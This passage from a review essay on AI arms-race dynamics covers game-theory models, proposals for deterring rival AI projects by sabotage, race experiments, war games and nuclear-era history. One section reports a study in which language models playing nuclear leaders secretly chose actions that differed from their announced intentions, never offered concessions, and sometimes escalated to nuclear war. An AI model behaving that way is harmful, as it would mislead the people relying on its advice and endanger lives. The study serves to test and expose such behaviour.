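A simplified example, which is not in the paper, shows how C affects the choice. Suppose W is 1, the two states are equally capable and the rival pauses. If racing raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.8(0.85 − 0.15C). Racing is the better choice only if C is below 1.5. The state therefore races unless it thinks the loss from a catastrophe, compared with a safe defeat, would be at least 1.5 times the gain from a safe victory.

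If the rival races instead, a state wins half the time by racing too and 20% of the time by pausing. Racing is then worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing 0.2 − 0.12C, so racing is the better choice until C reaches 7.5. When C is between 1.5 and 7.5, each state will do whatever it expects the other to do, which makes this a trust dilemma.

The appendix to the paper gives the general rule. Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state prefers to pause against a pausing rival if

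C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))q − 1,

and against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(exp(0.15/σ) − 1)q − 1.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Trust each does what it expects of the other. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, and in Safe Harmony both pause. The table gives the values of C, calculated from the appendix, that lead to each world when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

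| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The leader is more willing to pause because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has more to gain from cutting corners, so a leader that acts responsibly may lose the race to it. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to sprint is strongest when the states are level. But by their own formulas, a small lead is worse than a tie, because it makes the laggard more eager to race while the leader still has reason to fear it.

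For equally capable states, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two boundaries from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues take the effect of σ to mean that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible encourages restraint. But one state always wins in their formula, so σ works more like luck. Luck also made racing less attractive in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

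The 15% figure is the weakest part of the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including the 2023 expert survey, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those answers do not show how much more dangerous a race is than a pause, which is the quantity the model uses. If the added risk were 5% instead of 15% in the simplified example, and everything else stayed the same, racing would be the better choice until C reached 6.5.

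Roussel and colleagues say their model differs from the 2013 race model partly because it lets the harm from a catastrophe (C) exceed the value of victory (W). That is a smaller change than it sounds, since a high C has the same effect as low enmity. When W is 1, a C of 1.5 corresponds to an enmity of 0.4. The bigger change is that states can only pause or race.

Governments act on the cost they perceive, which may differ greatly from the true cost. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing American polls. In 2023, YouGov found that 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI put humanity at risk. About 60% supported a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. In 2025, a Future of Life Institute poll found that 64% wanted no superintelligence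 until developers could show that it was safe and controllable.

These polls asked different questions, so they cannot show whether concern is rising. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and two of the paper's seven researchers are affiliated with it. None of the polls covers China, although a moratorium would depend just as much on what the Chinese government believed. Roussel and colleagues also cite the safety summits and institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024, but a government can fund safety research and still want to win the race. They admit that elected leaders think about the next election and may not choose what is best for their country in the long run.

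### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that states would honour a moratorium without the threat of force. They expect threats of sabotage to restrain states instead, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A state starts a project to reach superintelligence before anyone else.
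2. Its rivals find out through espionage.
3. They decide that the project threatens their survival, because its makers will either dominate them or lose control of the AI.
4. They disable the project, using as little force as they can.
5. States that foresee all this do not start such projects, or agree to let rivals inspect them.

The fourth step could involve several kinds of attack, starting with insiders or hackers secretly corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes would come next, followed by attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

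They also think a state could not protect its project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore regard mutual sabotage as the situation great powers are already in, even if those powers do not recognise it. Their main precedent, the Stuxnet attack, was not aimed at an AI project.

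To keep this standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes. They also suggest agreements not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help states avoid attacking data centres that only serve ordinary customers. An AI inspector might one day read a rival's code and report whether it broke the rules without revealing any secrets. The standoff is meant to give states time to make such arrangements, not to last for decades.

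A state that relied on sabotage would have to detect a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. A secret government project would be harder to spy on. Outsiders might also miss the crucial event, when AI systems begin to do AI research by themselves, because it could happen in an existing data centre.

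The attack would also have to be well timed. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that automated research could compress a decade of AI progress into a year, so a state that waited for proof might have only months to act. Attacking early would risk hitting a harmless commercial project. Even a successful attack might only delay the rival, since a copy of the weights stored outside the data centre would survive.

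Secrecy can also undermine deterrence, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some attacks because they leave few traces and resemble the ordinary failures of a training run. A project's owners might put such sabotage down to bad luck and carry on, or blame a rival for a genuine fault and retaliate. Open attacks avoid this confusion but are much more likely to start a war.

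Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme, and cite differing views by Hendrycks and colleagues, by David Abecassis, and by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Abecassis discusses what would have to change for mutual sabotage to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues also cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

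### When a state might attack first

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. States that feared a decisive shift in power have sometimes gone to war to prevent it, but Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders have never encountered a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing project. Rendall and colleagues cite a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on this point.

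They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a government scores domination by its rival at −100 and nuclear war at −200. It believes an attack would halve the rival's chance of gaining dominance but have a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. If it puts the rival's chance of dominance at 30%, waiting scores −30 and attacking scores −35, so it waits. If new intelligence raises that chance to 80%, waiting scores −80 and attacking scores −60, so it attacks, even though it is no more aggressive than before and the risk of nuclear war is the same.

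A crisis over Taiwan would be particularly dangerous because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would add to the tension there. A government that wanted to slow its rival could also justify acting over Taiwan without mentioning superintelligence.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the ways a state can avert preventive attacks into three kinds: protecting its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring its rivals, for example by sharing technology. Protecting facilities conflicts with mutual sabotage, which works only if data centres remain easy to attack. A state that started burying its data centres to prevent a war might convince its rivals that they had to strike before it finished. Retaliation is hard when an attack is hidden and nobody can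 prove its source.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster however AGI develops. The policy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. A country that could survive falling behind would have less reason to attack the leader, or to panic and race.

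### Whether faster development would be safer

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing exposes the United States to three risks: it could lose the race, provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or help create an AI that nobody controls. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but loss of control is a new risk, and it would harm the winner as much as the loser.

Sarah Kreps disagrees that speed is the main danger. In her own chapter of the collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders misjudged each other through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances governments have to make a fatal mistake. She thinks a faster race would be safer if everyone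 could see roughly how the others were doing.

Kreps also expects AGI to make crises easier to manage. It could simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and warn leaders of consequences they had missed. Governments and companies could keep control of their own systems while following common rules for testing forecasts. If two enemies' systems predicted similar results from a blockade, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

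Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments and rival companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if the designs remain secret. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy. Kreps concedes that openness poses a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. If both sides hid their work, a faster race would give each less time to find out what the other was doing.

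Her argument also depends on her assumption that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long and dangerous wait. Miles Brundage, who considers speed itself a danger, predicts in the same collection that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and hurrying would shorten it only slightly.

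Clear information could also give a government a stronger reason to attack, if it removed any doubt that a rival was months from dominance. Kreps's case is strongest if AGI is a forecasting tool that both sides can share, and weakest if it quickly leads to a superintelligence that only one side owns. The argument also addresses only the risk of war. Better forecasts of a rival's behaviour would not make an AI easier to control, and a faster race would leave developers less time to learn how to control it.

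Rendall and colleagues prefer measures that a state can take without trusting its rival. No country gains if another loses control of a superintelligence, so they suggest that whoever learns how to align one should share the method. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because an alignment method might tempt more people to build a superintelligence, whereas those devices did not make building a bomb more attractive.

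## Experiments and war games

In formal models of AI races, competitors understand their own interests and act on them. To see how people actually behave, researchers have paid volunteers to compete in a simplified race and asked officials and experts to play out imaginary AI crises. Researchers have also had language models play the leaders of nuclear states.

### A race for a £2 prize

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds volunteers for research, and 340 finished the experiment. Each played a company racing an anonymous stranger's company for "technological supremacy".

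In each round, both players simultaneously chose whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. Between rounds, players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

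Unsafe development also paid more straight away. Two safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If the two players' choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player earned 0.6. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

The winner of a race risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The researchers calculated the probability of a setback by multiplying the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Losers faced no risk and kept what they had earned.

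The table, calculated from these rules, gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

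At 10%, a player does better with unsafe development whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player choosing between these two strategies does best by matching the rival, as in a trust dilemma.

### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions. They expected players facing a maximum risk of 90% to play more safely than players facing 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, which they measured by offering a choice of six gambles, to affect how often they chose unsafe development.

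Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict what they did in the race.

The researchers added the 10% group later, because the first players had not behaved as their original model predicted. This group chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups is statistically significant but fairly small, and one caption reverses it. The difference may have causes other than risk, because the 10% group played after the other two had finished, and 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics, the risk level made no significant difference to choices after the first round.

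Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 players made after the first round. Most clearly, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The coefficient for a rival's unsafe move was 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the most detailed version of the analysis.

The coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of an unsafe choice divided by the chance of a safe one. An increase of 0.607 multiplies the odds by about 1.83, so an unsafe move by the rival would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to 65%. This figure applies to a player who had just chosen safe development and had an average lead or deficit. The p-value means that if rivals' moves had no effect, a result at least this strong would appear by chance in about one experiment in 500.

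The evidence about falling behind is weaker. Each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.34, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. The p-value is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round.

The estimate also applies only when both players had just chosen safe development. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. This may be because unsafe choices put players ahead in the first place, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it. The claim in the paper's title that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is therefore stronger than its evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against reading these associations as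 cause and effect.

Both findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their registered predictions had failed. If someone tests for 20 patterns that do not exist, on average one will pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. Researchers who have seen the data can also choose the analysis that gives the clearest result, without meaning to mislead. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered statistical model, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move falls to 0.282, with a p-value of 0.057. That model accounts for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, which leaves less for the rival's latest move to explain. A new experiment with new players, and with the effect predicted in advance, would test whether it is real.

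The researchers also ran a simulation like the one by Han and colleagues, in which players tend to copy more successful strategies. They added the strategy of starting unsafely and then copying the rival's last move. The simulation reproduced the general pattern of the results, but it is not independent support for them. Fernández Domingos and Han picked its strategies after seeing how people had played, and it fitted best when the simulated players paid little attention to which strategy earned more.

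If a rival's moves did influence players, fear may not be the reason. Matching an unsafe rival usually earned more money, so calm players interested only in money might have done the same.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether racing makes people less careful, because everybody in it was racing. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology without a rival. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. A shared danger might make players more careful, because they would not want to cause a catastrophe, or less careful, because their own restraint would not protect them from an unsafe rival.

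A government also differs from a volunteer playing for a few pounds. It can negotiate, spy on its rival and take months to decide, and its officials have to justify the decision to one another. The experiment is evidence only that a rival's conduct may affect individuals' choices more than a large change in the stated risk does.

### People playing governments

War games include some things that laboratory experiments leave out, such as negotiation, argument and surprise. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play states, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The teams decide how to develop and use AI, and a moderator works out the consequences.

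TIME watched a game in Paris whose 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had tried to hold back Chinese AI by blocking all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has advanced chip factories.

The American team's decision is some evidence of how informed people behave when they feel they are in a race. The greater danger to Taiwan is much weaker evidence, because it came from the moderator's judgement and not from a choice by anybody in Beijing. A moderator who thought China would respond by building its own chip factories could have sent the game in another direction.

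The game's facilitators have described what they saw in 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly made international agreements on AI but found it hard to make them robust. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of AI development. These themes came up in many games, so they are unlikely to reflect one group's personalities. But all the games shared a design, and the facilitators were interpreting games they had run themselves, without a controlled comparison between groups that raced and groups that did not.

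The games can reveal moves that formal models omit. In most models of a race, a state chooses only how careful to be, but the American team in Paris attacked its rival's supply of chips. The games cannot show how likely a real government is to do the same, because players risk nothing by being bold and may choose whatever makes the game interesting.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, by contrast, everyone is on the same side. Participants play the president's most senior security officials, meeting as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, and recommend how the government should respond to an AI crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Each scenario combines an immediate threat to American security or the economy with a development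 that might be a step towards a world transformed by AI.

Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine such scenarios in about a year. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours on them. At two hours a session, that is an average of at least 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of players in the hundreds.

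Repeating a scenario with different people helps to separate a general difficulty from one group's mistake. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), for example, draws on four runs of the same crisis. That is still very few. If half of all groups would make a certain mistake, there is about a 6% chance that all four would avoid it.

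RAND uses the exercises mainly to find gaps in the government's preparations. After the games on the "Viral Uplift" scenario, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposed tracking the spread of dangerous AI, improving early warning of biological threats and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence. It also suggested preparing plans, called playbooks, for using these capabilities in a crisis.

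This is a sensible use of a war game. If experienced officials discover during an exercise that nobody could warn them of a biological threat in time, the gap exists whether or not the scenario is realistic. The exercises are much weaker evidence about an international race, because the players advise one government and face no second team that can surprise them. They cannot show whether an American threat would make China hold back or speed up. Two hours is also a short time to simulate weeks of argument between departments that have budgets and reputations to protect.

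### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers can run far more games if language models replace human players. Defence ministries are already exploring the use of AI to help make decisions in a crisis, so the models' behaviour also matters in its own right.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave a crisis between the United States and China to models and to national security experts. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's framing. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests newer models on escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons, and arms control.

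Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had a leader inclined to take risks. The crises included a struggle over resources, a test of an alliance, a threat to a regime's survival and a fear that the enemy was about to strike first.

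On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time. Occasionally the software replaced a model's action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

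The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides if both sides of its game against itself count, so the 7% for Gemini is one case and the 14% for GPT-5.2 is two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions: a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

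Claude started no all-out wars, but 14 games are too few for that to be very reassuring. A model that started one in 19% of its games would still have about a 5% chance of starting none in 14.

The models could choose from 30 actions, but none ever chose any of the eight that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

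Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then, close to the deadline, ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The simulated accident turned the strikes into all-out war.

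This result bears on an AI race because a government that expected its rival to have superintelligence by a certain month would feel it faced a deadline too. But Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a time limit, and he acknowledges that something else in the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed to the change.

Other conclusions in the paper rest on little evidence. Payne argues that conflict speeds up when each side believes the other's threats, citing Claude's game against itself, which reached nuclear weapons on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 and its copy found each other just as credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns. He also finds that models in the games about a rising power always wanted to act before the balance shifted. But the instructions for those games included a warning that the rising power's opportunity might not come again, so the models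 may have been responding to that warning.

The game's design probably also encouraged escalation. Every game ended with a winner, and no real city was at stake. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but no humans played the same game for comparison. Human players might also have used nuclear weapons more freely than real leaders have.

We cannot infer from Payne's results how often an army with an AI adviser would use nuclear weapons. His models played heads of state, and their choices took effect immediately. An officer would more likely ask a model for options, and a commander could reject all of them. A defence ministry might also train its own version to behave differently.

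The games do show how a model could mislead the people relying on it. An army that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have found it passive, perhaps too passive, and might have been unprepared for its advice under a deadline. Payne therefore recommends testing models under different time pressures and in different scenarios. The complete absence of concessions would be harder to notice, because a commander choosing among a model's suggestions may not realise that a way out is missing.

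## Historical cases of weapons races and of a terrorist weapons programme

Unlike players in a war game, governments that raced to build weapons had to live with the results. Historians and official inquiries have since examined many of those governments' secret records. These cases can show whether something people expect of an AI race has happened before, and why, but there are too few of them to show how often a race ends badly.

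### Racing Germany after Germany had given up

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In 1940 the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote the memorandum that started British work on the bomb. They argued that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon, so the best answer to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Toby Ord (2022) considers the scientists' fear reasonable. Germany made a serious political commitment to atomic research before the United States did, and it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the bomb.

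American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in the summer of 1942. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did. The United States spent $1.8 billion on the bomb over the next three years, compared with $15 million in the previous three. At about the time Compton wrote, the German authorities were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort to pursue during the war. Their programme stayed small and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

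British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not treat this as final while any real doubt remained. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of Allied scientists and soldiers following the advancing armies, captured German research papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* recounts that the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, years later called the papers "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no bomb. Goudsmit was less certain at the time, and Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in 1945.

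In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat explains why he left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in December 1944. He had joined only to stop a Nazi victory, and in March 1944 he was shocked to hear Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he adds that the size of the American effort convinced him that Germany could not match it during the war.

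Rotblat was the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. He recalled that some colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few feared for their careers, and most were content to let others decide how to use their work. He wrote this 40 years later, and according to CERN Courier, the circumstances of his departure were much more complicated than his account suggests.

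Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Manhattan Project tested its first bomb. The project had begun out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after that fear had gone. The United States was still fighting Japan, and Groves was already thinking about the Soviet Union, so the project's leaders had new uses for a bomb. They also had factories, a large staff and a deadline. If a "Manhattan Project" for AI were started to beat China, and China turned out not to be racing, its leaders would probably find other reasons to continue too.

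The race also helped other countries. Ord thinks signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, and Soviet spies inside the project saved their country a great deal of research. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had suggested bringing the Soviet Union in as a partner to avoid a later arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill refused. Ord thinks the Americans and British would have lost little by making the offer, since the Soviets were getting the secrets anyway.

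### Checking whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air. The heat from that reaction could set off the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the world. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer told Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk. In the 2013 race model's terms, Compton's enmity was below 1, because he thought a disaster would be worse than a rival's victory.

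The physicists then calculated whether the fire could spread, which would happen only if the reactions released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. They concluded that it would not spread, and that Teller's first assumptions had been much too pessimistic. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists found that the energy losses always exceed the gains. They still recommended further work because their argument was complicated and rested on few experiments. The public was already discussing the question when Hans Bethe (1946), another of the project's physicists, examined it in a magazine article.

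The physicists checked despite the race, and they got the right answer. Ord objects that wartime secrecy ruled out independent review, and that the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to go ahead. He suggests that the project could have asked a second team to work on the problem separately, and a third to make the strongest possible case for stopping.

He also doubts that anyone should have been so confident in the result. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons, but the explosion was three times as powerful because they had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on their calculation than the first group and knew more about the physics. AI developers are in a worse position than either group because they have no accepted theory for calculating how a superintelligence would behave.

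### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 by about 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

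The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and even that was probably too high. President Eisenhower had long doubted the alarming figures, partly because of photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union, but for years he could not explain his doubts without revealing the flights.

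Belfield and Ruhl (2022) argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* that mistaken fears about rivals' technology have led the United States to rush to build weapons it did not necessarily need. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large nuclear arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

The false estimates explain only part of the build-up. Kennedy's government settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles after satellites had disproved the missile gap, partly because the air force and its supporters in Congress were demanding many more. The atomic bomb programme had also continued after the fear that prompted it was gone.

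For years after the missile gap, American forecasts were usually too low, according to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who also argued in the 1970s that the United States had not started the arms race. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, cites Wohlstetter in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (2020), along with Colin Gray's view that each country arms for reasons of its own. An article in War on the Rocks recommends three Cold War studies that questioned whether "arms race" was a useful description of what the two sides were buying. A government told that it is losing an AI race therefore has good reason to doubt the estimate, but no reason to assume that its rival is weaker than estimated.

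### Haste at Windscale

Britain decided to build its own bomb after the US Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946. Its engineers built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium. They started the first in 1950, about three years after construction began, and Britain tested a bomb in 1952.

The builders considered safety. They cooled the reactors with air partly because a water-cooled design could have run out of control if it lost its water. Late in construction, the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on adding chimney filters, which some colleagues mocked as "Cockcroft's folly".

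The pressure grew in the mid-1950s, when the government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could stop it from testing one. Windscale had too few experienced staff for its workload. Its managers used the reactors to make materials that the designers had not planned for, and changed the core's contents to increase output, which left less room for error.

Graphite in the reactors stored energy during normal running, and the operators had to heat it from time to time to release that energy safely. In October 1957 they applied heat a second time during one of these releases, relying on instruments that did not measure the hottest parts. The fuel caught fire, and they did not discover it for two days. They put the fire out with water, without knowing whether this would cause an explosion. Cockcroft's filters trapped some of the radioactive material, but the government still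 banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. A 2007 reassessment estimated that the fire might have caused about 240 cancers.

William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb, chaired the official inquiry. It blamed the second heating, inadequate instruments, mistakes of judgement and poor organisation. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of the British nuclear programme, later described how demands for production had overstretched the staff.

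This is reasonable evidence that haste contributed to the accident, but not proof that a slower programme would have avoided it. Britain's engineers knew little about how graphite behaved in a reactor and might have made the same mistake with more time. The race also affected what happened afterwards. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld Penney's full report partly because he feared it would harm negotiations to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. The public did not see the report until 1988.

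### Secrecy at Sverdlovsk

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from making or keeping germ weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet government then greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The army did not tell local doctors what had happened. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Doctors could have warned and treated people downwind sooner if they had known the spores were in the air, so the secrecy may have led to more deaths.

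The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty in 1980, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the story about the meat plausible. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, Meselson led a team to the city to investigate. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory during the day. Animals had died of anthrax further along the same line. The team published this in 1994, 15 years after the accident.

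Sverdlovsk is good evidence that a government can break a treaty on a large scale for years if nobody is allowed to check. The release itself is only weak evidence that secrecy makes such work less safe, because open laboratories have accidents too. Some former Soviet officials later said they had assumed the Americans were also cheating. This resembles a trust dilemma, except that one side had stopped, since President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

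### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio founded in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse. After a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, he decided to bring it about himself. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. About a dozen members of its inner circle carried out the cult's attacks, while ordinary members helped run the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for.

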